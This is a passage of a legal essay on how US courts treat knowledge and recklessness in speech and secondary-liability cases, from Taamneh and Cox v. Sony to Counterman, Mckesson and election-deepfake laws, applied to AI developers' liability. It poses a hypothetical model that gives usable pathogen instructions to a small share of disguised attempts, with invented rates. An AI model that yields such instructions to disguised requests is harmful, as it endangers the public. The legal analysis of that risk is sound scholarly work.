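On 1 January 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit members and raise money, and had removed too little of its material. They also alleged that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS videos to the people most likely to watch them.

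In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the family had no claim even if these allegations were true. The Court accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities. But the family also had to show that the companies had knowingly and substantially helped with the Reina attack, and they did not allege that the gunman had ever used the platforms. The Court worried that a looser rule would make any communications provider liable for its customers' wrongdoing once it knew that some of them were wrongdoers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, reads the case as holding that generalised knowledge is not enough when a service is open to everyone.

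But a defendant does not need to know every detail. The Court took its framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which an appeals court held Linda Hamilton liable for a murder she did not know about. Her partner, a burglar, went out most evenings and came home with antiques and jewellery, and she kept his books. He killed a man during one of the burglaries. Hamilton was liable because she had knowingly helped with the thefts, and violence was a foreseeable risk of them.

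The *Taamneh* opinion also treats knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so a plaintiff who proves more direct and substantial help may need less evidence of the defendant's state of mind. The Court did not rule out liability for a company that sells a terrorist group wares so "dangerous" that an attack is foreseeable. It cited a 1943 case about a distributor that had mailed an illicit operation far more morphine than normal. Plaintiffs in an AI case would rely on this passage, although in both examples there is something suspicious about the particular buyer.

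In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the defendant's knowledge was much closer to particular knowledge. Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that record labels sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014, identifying accounts that appeared to be sharing files illegally. In those two years, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable, on the theory that a supplier is liable if it provides a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe.

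The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that result. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Taken literally, this means a provider can know exactly which accounts are infringing and not be liable.

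Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had gone too far. She would have let courts infer intent from a provider's knowledge that infringement was substantially certain, but she concluded that Cox did not know enough to meet that standard. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that someone was likely to infringe again over that connection, but not which member of the household was responsible or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. It would know even less about who was using a connection that serves a hospital or university housing.

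Ochoa prefers Sotomayor's approach and argues that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony, which won a 1984 case about video recorders, had no contact with its customers after the sale and could not tell which of them were infringing, but an internet provider can cut off a customer once it learns he is infringing. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, defend the ruling. They accept that Cox would not be liable even if a customer announced that he planned to pirate music, and point out that the electricity company would not be liable either. They also acknowledge that hosting platforms may now argue that they lack the required intent even after being notified of a specific infringing file.

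Ochoa's distinction would divide AI developers by how they release their models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and close accounts. A company that publishes the model's weights for anyone to download is more like the maker of a video recorder, because it usually cannot know who is using the model or stop them.

*Taamneh* interprets a terrorism statute using the common law of aiding and abetting, and *Cox* concerns liability under the Copyright Act for other people's infringement. Neither is a First Amendment ruling. Congress could amend either statute to make general knowledge sufficient, and the companies would then need a constitutional argument that neither decision provides. *Walters* is partly constitutional, because the First Amendment requires public figures to prove actual malice, though Georgia's own defamation law also requires fault.

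Other federal rules show that what a defendant must have known depends heavily on the statute. In trademark law, a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing, which Ochoa thinks sounds like negligence. By contrast, the copyright rules that protect hosting sites require a site to act only when it knows of specific infringing material. Courts read them this way because the statute also provides that sites need not look for infringement, and requiring them to act on general knowledge would in effect force them to look. A judge interpreting "knowingly" in an AI law that requires developers to test and monitor their models could not rely on that reasoning.

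### A developer that has measured the danger

Suppose the safety engineer's memo about pathogen instructions had included a figure: the model gave usable instructions in 3 of every 1,000 disguised attempts. If each attempt after release succeeds at the same rate *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 of the successful attempts leads to a deadly attack. (Both numbers are invented, and a real developer would have much less confidence in the second.)

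| Disguised attempts after release | Chance of at least one usable answer | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

A developer that expects 2,000 attempts is practically certain that its model will give dangerous instructions to somebody. Its testers have read examples, so it also knows roughly what those instructions will contain and why they are dangerous. The developer does not know who will receive them and is nowhere near practically certain that anyone will die.

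With a million attempts, an attack becomes very likely too, even though the model is no more dangerous per attempt. If courts added up the risks, a popular developer would "know" that it was causing deaths while a small competitor with an identical model would not. Similarly, a large carmaker is practically certain that people will die in its cars next year, but few would say that it knowingly kills them. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, suggests a way to avoid this result. Courts would infer intent from near-certainty only if the defendant was nearly certain of harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group within a limited area. The victims of a pandemic or a cyberattack are unlikely to fit that description.

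If the families in the pathogen case sued for aiding and abetting, the developer would rely on *Taamneh*, because it offered the same service to everyone and knew nothing about this attacker. The families could answer that their case is stronger because the attacker used the model's instructions to kill people, whereas nobody claimed that the Istanbul gunman had used Twitter. They could add that the model composed the instructions, while the platforms only transmitted and recommended what other people had written. These differences mostly concern how much help the developer gave. On the sliding scale, they might reduce how much proof of knowledge the families need, but probably not to zero. If a court extended *Cox* beyond copyright, the families would almost certainly lose, because a general-purpose model has many lawful uses and the developer did not encourage this one.

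A ban on knowingly releasing a dangerous model would avoid much of this problem. It could, for example, apply to any model that gives usable pathogen instructions at more than a stated rate. The ban would then require knowledge of a fact about the model, and the memo shows that the developer knew this fact quite precisely. The information in the memo is general knowledge about the model's answers, but it is particular knowledge about the model itself.

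Such a law would also address part of Brennan's concern in *Smith*. The developer would not have to read every answer in advance, and it could find out before release whether it was over the limit. A developer that never ran the tests would be harder to hold liable, unless a court found that it had been wilfully blind.

The stated rate is essential, though, because no amount of testing is likely to bring a capable model's failure rate to exactly zero. If *any* known failure rate were enough, every developer that tested honestly would have the required knowledge, just as every large bookseller in 1959 presumably knew that some title in the shop might be obscene. In the bookshop calculation, *k*, the chance that a court finds knowledge, would be close to 1 for all these developers, and the law would operate much like strict liability for companies that test. A careful developer and a careless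 one may well have read the same test results, so to tell them apart, a court has to ask how large the risk was and whether the developer had a good enough reason to take it.

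## Recklessness: why the Supreme Court chose it

After *Smith*, a state had to prove something about a bookseller's state of mind, but the Court had not decided which mental state was enough. In later speech cases it has often chosen recklessness, adopting that standard in 1964 for false statements about public officials and extending it to threats in 2023.

### *Sullivan* and actual malice

The advertisement in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, paid for by supporters of the civil-rights movement, appeared in March 1960 and described how the authorities in Montgomery had treated student protesters and Martin Luther King Jr. It got some details wrong, saying for example that the authorities had arrested King seven times rather than four. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued even though the advertisement did not name him. Under Alabama law, the newspaper's only real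 defence was to prove that the statements were true in every detail, so it could be liable for an honest mistake.

Justice Brennan, who had written *Smith*, relied on it. He argued that if critics of the government must guarantee that every factual claim is true, they will hold back even true statements because they doubt they can prove them in court or cannot afford to try. The Court therefore held that a public official must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or showed "reckless disregard of whether it was false or not". It called this standard "actual malice", although the test does not concern spite. Later cases extended the rule to public figures.

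The newspaper had articles in its own files that contradicted the advertisement, and nobody had checked them. Brennan thought this showed negligence at most. He wrote that the articles did not prove the newspaper "knew" of the errors, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to know of them. An AI company could make the same argument about a safety memo that never reached the executives who approved a release.

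*Sullivan* did not define reckless disregard. The Court did so in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). Phil St. Amant, a political candidate, had read on television a union member's claim that a deputy sheriff had taken money from a union leader. Louisiana's highest court considered St. Amant reckless because he had not checked the claim. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice White wrote that the plaintiff must show that the speaker actually had "serious doubts" about the truth of the statement, even if a prudent person would have investigated first.

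White conceded that this might seem to reward ignorance, since a publisher who never asks questions has fewer doubts. He accepted that drawback because public debate needed the protection. But he added that a defendant cannot win merely by swearing that he believed the story. Jurors may disbelieve him if he invented it, took it from an anonymous telephone call, had obvious reasons to distrust his source, or published a story so improbable that only a reckless person would have repeated it.

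### Private plaintiffs and private matters

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) arose after a magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, falsely called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Leninist" and accused him of helping to frame a policeman. By a 5–4 vote, the Court held that Gertz did not have to prove actual malice to recover his losses. It reasoned that private people have not chosen public life, as most public figures have, and lack the access to newspapers that public figures can usually use to respond. States may therefore let private plaintiffs recover for their actual injuries under any standard except liability without fault, and most states use negligence.

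Gertz still had to prove actual malice if he wanted punitive damages, or damages that a jury presumes without evidence of loss. The majority worried that juries would use such awards to punish unpopular opinions. So in a single lawsuit over one article, negligence can be enough for compensation, while punishment requires at least recklessness.

The Court relaxed this further in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit-reporting agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy, and a jury awarded the contractor $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Court upheld the award without requiring proof of actual malice. The lead opinion reasoned that speech on purely private matters is of less First Amendment concern, and that a confidential credit report contributes little to public debate.

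### The case against Billy Counterman

Some of Counterman's messages to the singer were banal, such as wishing her good morning or asking whether she wanted anything from the shop. In others he seemed to be watching her. He asked whether he had seen her in a white Jeep and mentioned "physical sightings". Several were hostile, including one that told her "staying in cyber life is going to kill you" and another that included the word "Die." None of the messages that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted said outright that he would hurt her, but she believed he might. She slept badly and stopped walking alone.

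Prosecutors had only Counterman's own claims as evidence that he had followed her, so they relied entirely on the messages. According to a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, they brought three charges but dropped the ones for harassment and for stalking by making a credible threat. The remaining charge required proof that he had knowingly and repeatedly contacted her in a way that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress, and that did cause her such distress. Colorado therefore had to prove that he contacted her knowingly, but not that he foresaw the distress.

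Counterman argued that the First Amendment protected his messages unless they were true threats. The trial judge applied Colorado's objective test, found that a reasonable person would consider them threatening, and let the case go to a jury, which convicted him. An appeals court affirmed, also without considering whether he understood that the messages were threatening. The Supreme Court took the case because lower courts disagreed about whether the speaker's understanding mattered.

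Seven justices decided that the First Amendment requires the state to prove that a defendant prosecuted for threats had some understanding that his statements were threatening. Justice Kagan, writing for a five-justice majority, held that the state must prove that Counterman "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his communications as threatening violence. Colorado had not proved this, so the Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back.

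Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, so a speaker can make a threat, and cause just as much fear, without understanding that it is one. Kagan's rule leaves some genuine threats unpunished only to limit the chilling effect on other speakers, not because the speaker's ignorance makes those threats valuable. She called this "strategic protection", a phrase from *Gertz*.

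### Why the Court stopped at recklessness

The argument about chilling explains why the majority rejected negligence, but it seems to support a rule even stricter than recklessness, because requiring knowledge or purpose would reassure lawful speakers more. Colorado would have had to prove under a purpose rule that Counterman wanted his words to frighten the singer, or under a knowledge rule that he was practically certain they would come across as threats. Recklessness requires only that he realised others could take them that way and sent them anyway.

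Kagan gave several reasons for choosing recklessness over purpose or knowledge. She acknowledged that even a recklessness requirement makes dangerous threats harder to prosecute. A higher requirement would make it harder still, because prosecutors seldom have direct evidence of what a defendant was thinking. It would also free reckless defendants, who are clearly to blame because they accepted a substantial risk of seriously harming someone, which is worse than making a bad mistake.

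She also thought the speech at stake was less valuable than the speech *Sullivan* protects. A strict libel rule discourages true statements about public officials, while a strict rule about threats mostly discourages hyperbole and angry jokes. Recklessness had governed libel suits by public figures for more than half a century, and few people had argued that the defendants needed more protection. The Court does require intent for incitement, because incitement is so close to political protest. She acknowledged that recklessness was a compromise in which "something is lost on both sides".

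The majority did not estimate how many prosecutions would fail under each rule or how much lawful speech each rule would protect. A court weighing a different kind of speech and harm could accept all of Justice Kagan's reasons and still choose another standard.

### Sotomayor's concurrence and two versions of recklessness

Justice Sotomayor would have ruled only on stalking, for which she thought recklessness was "amply sufficient," and left isolated threats for another case. Neither Counterman nor Colorado had asked the Court to adopt a recklessness rule, and almost all the briefing on it was a few pages at the end of the federal government's brief. Justice Gorsuch joined her on these points.

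If the Court had to decide the question for threats in general, Sotomayor would have required purpose or knowledge. She found no long tradition of punishing people for threats they did not mean to make. She also worried about online speech, which reaches strangers who lack context. For instance, a teenager might send a classmate violent song lyrics, and a jury unfamiliar with the music might take them literally.

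Sotomayor argued that prosecutors can now take a speech that falls short of incitement and charge it as a threat without proving intent. Her best example is Charles Evers, a civil-rights leader who told a crowd during a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi that anyone caught shopping in "racist stores" would get a broken neck. Evers surely knew that some listeners might feel threatened, but in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) the Court held that the First Amendment protected him from liability for the boycott's violence. Kagan replied that threats are usually further from political debate than incitement is, which is probably true on average but would not have helped Evers.

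Sotomayor also pointed out that recklessness has two meanings in the Court's cases. In ordinary criminal law, the risk must be substantial, but it "need not come anywhere close to a likelihood", as the lead opinion in *Borden* put it. In libel law, the speaker must have had serious doubts about the statement or a high degree of awareness that it was *probably* false. Sotomayor urged lower courts to use the stricter libel version for threats. Kagan quoted the ordinary definition and did not respond to the suggestion.

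The definition of recklessness could matter more for an AI catastrophe than the choice between recklessness and negligence. In the earlier example, a developer that expected 2,000 disguised attempts to obtain pathogen instructions faced a 0.6% chance that one would lead to a deadly attack. A jury could reasonably find a 0.6% chance of several hundred deaths substantial under the ordinary definition. But the victims' families would probably lose under a definition modelled on libel law, because the developer had good reason to think that no attack would happen.

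A court would also have to decide what the defendant must have been reckless about. In *Sullivan*, recklessness concerns whether a statement is false, and in *Counterman*, whether it is threatening. Neither case requires proof that the speaker foresaw the resulting injury. If a court applied this approach to AI, it might be enough that the developer disregarded a serious risk that its model would give out usable pathogen instructions, which the memo easily proves. A statute that requires reckless disregard of the catastrophe itself would then require more than the First Amendment does.

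### Barrett's dissent

Justice Barrett, joined by Justice Thomas, argued that the majority had treated an exception as the general rule. In her view, the First Amendment allows an objective test for nearly every category of unprotected speech. The table lists the different rules and the points on which the justices disagreed.

| Kind of speech | State of mind that the First Amendment requires |
|---|---|
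| Incitement | Intent |
| True threats | Recklessness, since *Counterman* |
| Defamation of public officials and public figures | Knowledge or recklessness about falsity |
| Defamation of private people, for actual losses | Negligence |
| Defamation of private people, for punitive damages | Knowledge or recklessness if the subject is of public concern, negligence if it is private |
| Obscenity | Knowledge of the contents is enough for Barrett; Kagan also requires some awareness of their character |
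| False or misleading advertising | None, on Barrett's reading |
| Fighting words (personal insults likely to provoke violence) | None beyond understanding the words, on Barrett's reading |

Barrett thought that the reason for *Sullivan*'s demanding standard does not apply to threats. False statements about public figures are close to valuable political speech, and their victims can answer them in public. Threats seldom contribute to public debate, and a victim cannot protect herself from violence by publishing a reply.

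Kagan answered some of these objections well. She pointed out that the Court has not upheld a conviction for fighting words in 80 years, which makes that category a weak basis for a new rule. She dismissed the comparison with advertising because advertisers are less likely to be deterred from lawful speech. That answer should not entirely reassure AI companies, because a government could say the same of a profitable chatbot service.

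Kagan had no comparable answer about private defamation. She wrote that she saw no reason to give threats "greater insulation" than defamation, but her rule protects threats more when the victim is a private person. Someone can recover her losses from a neighbour who negligently spreads a damaging lie about her, but apparently not from one who negligently threatens her life, even though, as Barrett observed, people presumably value their lives more than their reputations.

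The majority's result is easier to defend because Counterman faced criminal punishment. *Gertz* had already required recklessness for punitive damages in cases of public concern, while allowing compensation for negligence. Sotomayor drew this comparison in a footnote, saying that heavier liability can require a more culpable state of mind. But Kagan's majority opinion did not rely on it, and her reasoning about chilling speech is not limited to criminal cases.

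Barrett also argued that objective tests had caused little trouble in practice. Many states had long used them, most courts had upheld them, and Counterman's lawyers had struggled to name prosecutions that came close to punishing protected speech. This is weaker evidence than she suggested, since people who keep quiet for fear of prosecution don't appear in court records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also gave the Court a worrying example, a man who was jailed over a single Facebook comment. After an activist described being choked by a sheriff's deputy, the man proposed burning down a house, which could have been a real threat or just an expression of outrage.

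Barrett's criticism of the choice of recklessness is more persuasive. A higher standard would protect more speech but fewer victims, and she saw nothing in the Constitution that made the middle position correct. She called it a "Goldilocks judgment" and would have let legislatures decide, perhaps with a higher standard for crimes than for civil suits. Kagan replied that there are worse things than being "just right", but that does not explain why judges are better placed than legislators to find the right balance.

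In a related objection on his TeachPrivacy blog, Daniel Solove, a law professor who specialises in privacy, complained that the majority had ignored *Dun & Bradstreet* and its distinction between public and private matters. Counterman's messages expressed no ideas to the public and were aimed at one woman. Solove acknowledged that *Dun & Bradstreet* was a civil case, but argued that private speech does not become more valuable when the case is criminal.

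He is right that the value of the speech stays the same, although the threat of prison makes people more cautious. A rule based on his distinction would have worked well for Counterman but less well for an angry post about a politician, which might be both a threat and a comment on public affairs. Solove also thought the ruling perverse because the most frightening stalkers are often those who do not realise how they sound. Barrett raised the same problem and added that a devious speaker might escape liability by claiming not to have understood, and a lucky one by leaving no evidence of his thinking.

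Justice Thomas went further than Barrett and attacked *Sullivan* itself as policy presented as constitutional law. He listed several past and present justices who had questioned the decision, and he cited a 1993 article by Kagan. If the Court ever narrowed *Sullivan*, the recklessness rule in *Counterman* would lose much of its support. But for now, five justices have extended *Sullivan* to a new category of speech.

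### Whether negligence suits survive

The majority never said that its rule applies to civil suits over threats, but its reasoning suggests that it does. Kagan noted that the intent requirement for incitement and the recklessness rule for defamation both apply in civil and criminal cases. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Decides* (2023), predicted that courts would probably apply *Counterman* to damages and restraining orders too. Barrett also thought the rule would apply in civil cases, and considered that a serious drawback. A woman seeking a restraining order against an ex-husband would have to prove that he was aware his words could frighten her. Schools and government employers that discipline people for making threats could face the same difficulty.

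The decision's effect on speech other than threats is less clear. Read broadly, *Counterman* forbids courts to impose liability for speech under an objective standard unless an earlier case specifically allows it, but it can also be read as applying only to threats. The main test so far is a lawsuit against DeRay Mckesson, a prominent Black Lives Matter activist.

On 9 July 2016, Mckesson joined a protest in Baton Rouge over the police killing of Alton Sterling. Some of the crowd looted a shop and threw water bottles at the police, and people then moved onto a highway. Someone threw a rock or a piece of concrete that hit Officer John Ford in the face. Ford lost teeth, suffered a concussion and later left the police. Nobody has identified the thrower. Ford sued Mckesson for negligence, arguing that Mckesson had led the crowd onto the highway when he should have foreseen a violent confrontation.

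The federal appeals court for Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, known as the Fifth Circuit, allowed the claim in 2019. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2020 because it was unclear whether Louisiana law recognised such a claim. Louisiana's highest court said in 2022 that it did. In June 2023 the Fifth Circuit again held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, and eleven days later the Supreme Court decided *Counterman*.

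The Supreme Court declined to review Mckesson's case in April 2024. Justice Sotomayor (2024), in *Mckesson v. Doe*, explained that the refusal expressed no view on who was right. She read *Counterman* broadly. In her view, it bars an objective standard like negligence "for punishing speech" and interprets *Claiborne Hardware*, a civil case, to require intent. She expected the lower courts to give *Counterman* "full and fair consideration". Her statement does not bind them, and no other justice signed it.

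The trial judge ruled for Mckesson later that year. He found too little evidence that Mckesson had led the protest or caused the injury, and held that *Counterman* barred the claim in any event. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit reversed, 2–1. In *Ford v. Mckesson*, Judge Jones (2026) wrote that *Counterman* concerned an unrelated criminal offence and "changes nothing about this case". She added that even if Ford had to prove intent, a jury could find it, because a leader who sends people to block a road intends to produce disorder.

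Jones was more convincing when she said that *Counterman* decided only a case about threats, and that a three-judge panel must follow the Fifth Circuit's earlier rulings until the Supreme Court clearly overturns them. Her argument about intent is weaker. Judge King replied in dissent that Ford was suing over a thrown rock, and that there was no evidence that Mckesson intended anyone to throw it. King also quoted the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Bailey v. Iles* (2023), which said that mere negligence cannot support liability for incitement.

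In July 2026, the full Fifth Circuit voted ten to six against rehearing *Ford v. Mckesson*, and the opinions describe the dispute in two quite different ways. Judge Ho thought the First Amendment protects "protest, not trespass", and that a jury could treat Mckesson's behaviour as trespass. If the claim is about unlawful conduct, the rules for speech hardly matter. Judge Willett, writing for the dissenters, saw Mckesson as a political speaker facing financial ruin for a stranger's crime. He noted that Martin Luther King had led a march in Memphis in 1968 at which some participants broke windows, and argued that the panel's theory would have made King liable for any resulting injuries.

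Willett argued that *Counterman* rules out negligence when the speech is political advocacy, where the Court has demanded the most protection. He did not claim that it turns every speech case into a threats case. In response to the point that Ford wanted only damages, he cited the Court's statement in *Sullivan* that fear of a damages award may inhibit speakers more than fear of prosecution. That is a good reason to apply the First Amendment to civil suits, but it does not settle which state of mind plaintiffs must prove. In *Gertz*, which was also a civil suit, the Court accepted negligence.

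Negligence liability for speech therefore still exists, though its limits are uncertain. Private people can sue for defamation based on negligence under *Gertz*, which the Court did not question in *Counterman*. Malpractice suits, which the Court distinguished in *Chiles*, also remain possible, even though a professional can commit malpractice through advice alone. The hardest cases are those like Mckesson's, in which a plaintiff blames a speaker for someone else's violence.

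The families in the pathogen case would be in a position similar to Ford's. They could argue that pathogen instructions are very different from political advocacy, so Willett's strongest reason for requiring intent does not apply. The developer could answer that its case is better than Mckesson's because it told nobody to break any law, while Mckesson allegedly told people to break the law by blocking a road. Jones's opinion binds only the federal courts in three states, and judges elsewhere may prefer Sotomayor's reading.

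On 20 November 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear Mckesson's case. If the Court agrees, it could rule narrowly about protest leaders or decide more generally whether a speaker's negligence is enough for liability when a stranger commits the crime. A general ruling for Mckesson would give AI developers a strong argument against negligence suits over their models' answers, if courts treat those answers as the developer's speech.

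## What a mental-state requirement does not cure

In *Smith* and *Counterman*, the Supreme Court set aside judgments because the state did not have to prove enough about the defendant's state of mind. Those cases show that a mental-state requirement can be necessary, but not that one is ever sufficient. Congress and several states have passed speech laws that require knowledge, recklessness or intent and still lost in court.

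The main reason is that such a requirement protects people who make mistakes but does little for someone who knows what she is saying and has a right to say it.

### Speakers who were not mistaken

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send an "indecent" message online to someone the sender knew was under 18, or to "knowingly" display "patently offensive" sexual material where minors could see it. Adults have a First Amendment right to exchange much of this material. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the government argued that the knowledge requirement protected them, because adults talking among themselves would commit no crime unless they knew that a minor was present.

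Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, called this argument untenable because most online forums were open to anyone, so people who posted there would know that minors were probably reading. Requiring knowledge of a specific minor would not help, because anyone who disliked a discussion could log on and announce that his 17-year-old was there. Stevens also noted that a parent who e-mailed birth control information to a 17-year-old at college, knowing the child's age, could go to prison if people in the college town considered the message indecent. The Court struck down the provisions on indecent and patently offensive material but left the ban on obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect. Two justices would have upheld part of the law for messages whose sender knew that every recipient was a minor.

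A public chatbot resembles those forums, because its developer knows that some users are malicious.

The defendant in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) had lied deliberately. At his first meeting as a board member of a California water district, Xavier Alvarez falsely said that he was a retired marine and had received the Medal of Honor. Under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, anyone who "falsely represents himself or herself" to have received a military decoration could go to prison. The Act did not contain the word "knowingly", but five justices read it as covering only people who knew that their claim was false. Two of those five still voted with a plurality of four to strike the Act down.

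The government relied on *Sullivan* and similar cases, in which the Court had written that knowing falsehoods deserve no protection. Justice Kennedy replied for the plurality that libel law requires knowledge or recklessness in order to limit liability. A rule designed to tolerate speech, he wrote, "ought not blossom to become a rationale for a rule restricting it". Libel also requires harm to someone's reputation, and fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result. The Stolen Valor Act required no harm. Justice Breyer, who applied a more lenient test, accepted that a knowledge requirement gives honest speakers some breathing room, but he objected that the Act covered boasts in a bar as well as lies told for gain.

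Congress replaced the Act in 2013 with a law that covers only people who lie about medals with intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. This version is much safer from a First Amendment challenge because the intent requirement makes the offence a kind of fraud. A mental-state requirement can save a law if it confines the law to a category of unprotected speech, which the 2005 Act's knowledge requirement did not do.

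### Election deepfakes

Laws against election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) have given courts their best recent chance to apply these principles to AI. California's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) banned distributing certain deceptive election material "with malice, knowingly". It defined malice as knowing that the material was false or acting "with a reckless disregard for the truth", which is almost exactly the *Sullivan* test. Plaintiffs also had to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits.

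Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI-generated video parodying Kamala Harris, sued the day the governor signed the bill. Two weeks later, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), it permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against Kohls and the other plaintiffs.

Judge John Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. But the law singled out speech by subject and by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that were likely to hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. He applied strict scrutiny and thought the state had less restrictive options, such as fact-checking, public education and existing defamation law. Almost anyone who saw a deceptive video could sue over it, even if it hadn't harmed them. Satirists could avoid liability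 only by adding a label as large as the largest text on the screen, which Mendez wrote "would kill the joke". He also found the law vague, partly because the same fake might repel some voters and attract others. The state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video.

Mendez never mentions the malice requirement by name in his opinion. He came closest when he answered the state's argument that the law covered falsehoods meant to deceive voters, citing *Alvarez* to say that the Constitution protects even knowing falsehoods. That is too broad, since the *Alvarez* plurality accepted that governments may punish fraud and defamation, but he was right that knowledge and falsity do not remove protection on their own. After the 2024 order, Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that the judge seemed very sceptical about restricting even knowing falsehoods in election campaigns.

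A fuller discussion of malice would probably not have helped the state. The malice requirement protected people who shared a video because they believed it was real, but Mendez was mainly worried about satirists, who always meet the requirement because they know their videos are fake. Defamation law requires public figures who sue to prove the same state of mind, but Mendez treated it as an acceptable alternative because it limits lawsuits to people whom the falsehood actually harmed.

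Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 required recklessness twice: nobody could "recklessly distribute" materially deceptive media in an election season "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people voted. The satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged the law along with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI-generated images of the governor holding signs such as "Free speech is cancelled". O'Brien admitted she would intend to persuade residents to vote against the governor, or at least be reckless about doing so. Nearly everyone who campaigns tries to change how people vote, so this part of the requirement excluded almost nobody from the law.

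The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down Act 191 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), mostly for the same reasons as in California. It also objected that defamation and fraud typically require actual harm, while Act 191 required only a risk of it. The state argued that the recklessness requirement limited the law's scope. The court held that the requirement made the law worse, because speakers had to estimate the risk and officials could assess it according to their own biases. It therefore also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

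Much of the constitutional problem with Montana's deepfake law came from its intent requirement. The law covered people who paid for a campaign advertisement and knew, or should have known, that it contained a deepfake (Lutey, *Federal Judge Blocks Montana's AI Campaign Ad Law*, 2026). According to PJ Media's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026), the definition of a deepfake required an "intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party, or otherwise to deceive a voter. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that this requirement probably discriminated by viewpoint, because it treated equally deceptive fakes differently depending on whether they attacked or promoted a candidate. Her preliminary injunction protects only the political committee that sued and its leader.

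Minnesota's election-deepfake law remains in force, and courts have so far ruled only on standing and delay, not on whether it is constitutional. The law applies to a person who "knows or reasonably should know" that an item is a deepfake and spreads it with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Reason's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reproduces much of *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which a federal appeals court refused in February 2026 to block the law. Kohls lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, because he labels his videos as parody and a labelled parody is not a deepfake under the statute. A state legislator who had reposted his Harris video without a label did have standing, but the court denied her request because she had waited 16 months to challenge the law, which she had voted for.

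The social media company X Corp. has not done better. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that a judge put its constitutional claims on hold during Kohls's appeal but let it argue that section 230 overrides the Minnesota law. The judge then held that X lacked standing for that argument too. Bloomberg Law's *X's Preemption Claim on Minnesota Political Deepfakes Law Fails* reports her observation that X's filings did not show that it ever spreads deepfakes with the specific intent the law requires. An intent requirement can therefore also protect a law from early challenges, because fewer people have enough reason to fear prosecution under it. An AI company that insists it would never act recklessly might have similar difficulty challenging a recklessness statute early.

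### Where the requirement helped

*United States v. Williams* (2008) is probably the best example of a mental-state requirement that helped a law survive an overbreadth challenge. In 2002 the Court had struck down an earlier federal ban on promoting material as child pornography, partly because it also applied to people who merely possessed material that someone else had mislabelled. Congress then passed a new law that covered anyone who "knowingly" offered or requested material in a way that reflected a belief that it was child pornography, or that was intended to make someone else believe it was.

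An appeals court held this law invalid too. It imagined an e-mail with the subject line "Good pics of kids in bed" and a photograph of toddlers asleep in their pyjamas. The sender could be a proud grandparent, someone who likes to forward cute pictures with racy titles, or a child molester hoping to trade for something worse. Writing for seven justices, Justice Scalia replied that courts regularly decide what people believed or intended, and that these are ordinary questions of fact. On his reading, the law did not cover the grandparent. It was limited to offers and requests for illegal material, which the First Amendment does not protect.

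In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld an Illinois village's ordinance against a vagueness challenge. The ordinance required shops to obtain a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a record shop that displayed pipes near books and magazines about drugs, complained that it could not tell which items needed one. The Court disagreed, partly because "marketed for use" referred to the seller's own intent. It also said that a scienter requirement "may mitigate a law's vagueness", especially when the complaint is about fair warning. That statement is cautious, and it comes from a case about a business regulation, where the Court tolerates more vagueness than in a law about speech.

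The table compares these laws by whether people with a right to speak would often have the state of mind each law describes.

| Law | State of mind required | Would lawful speakers often have it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
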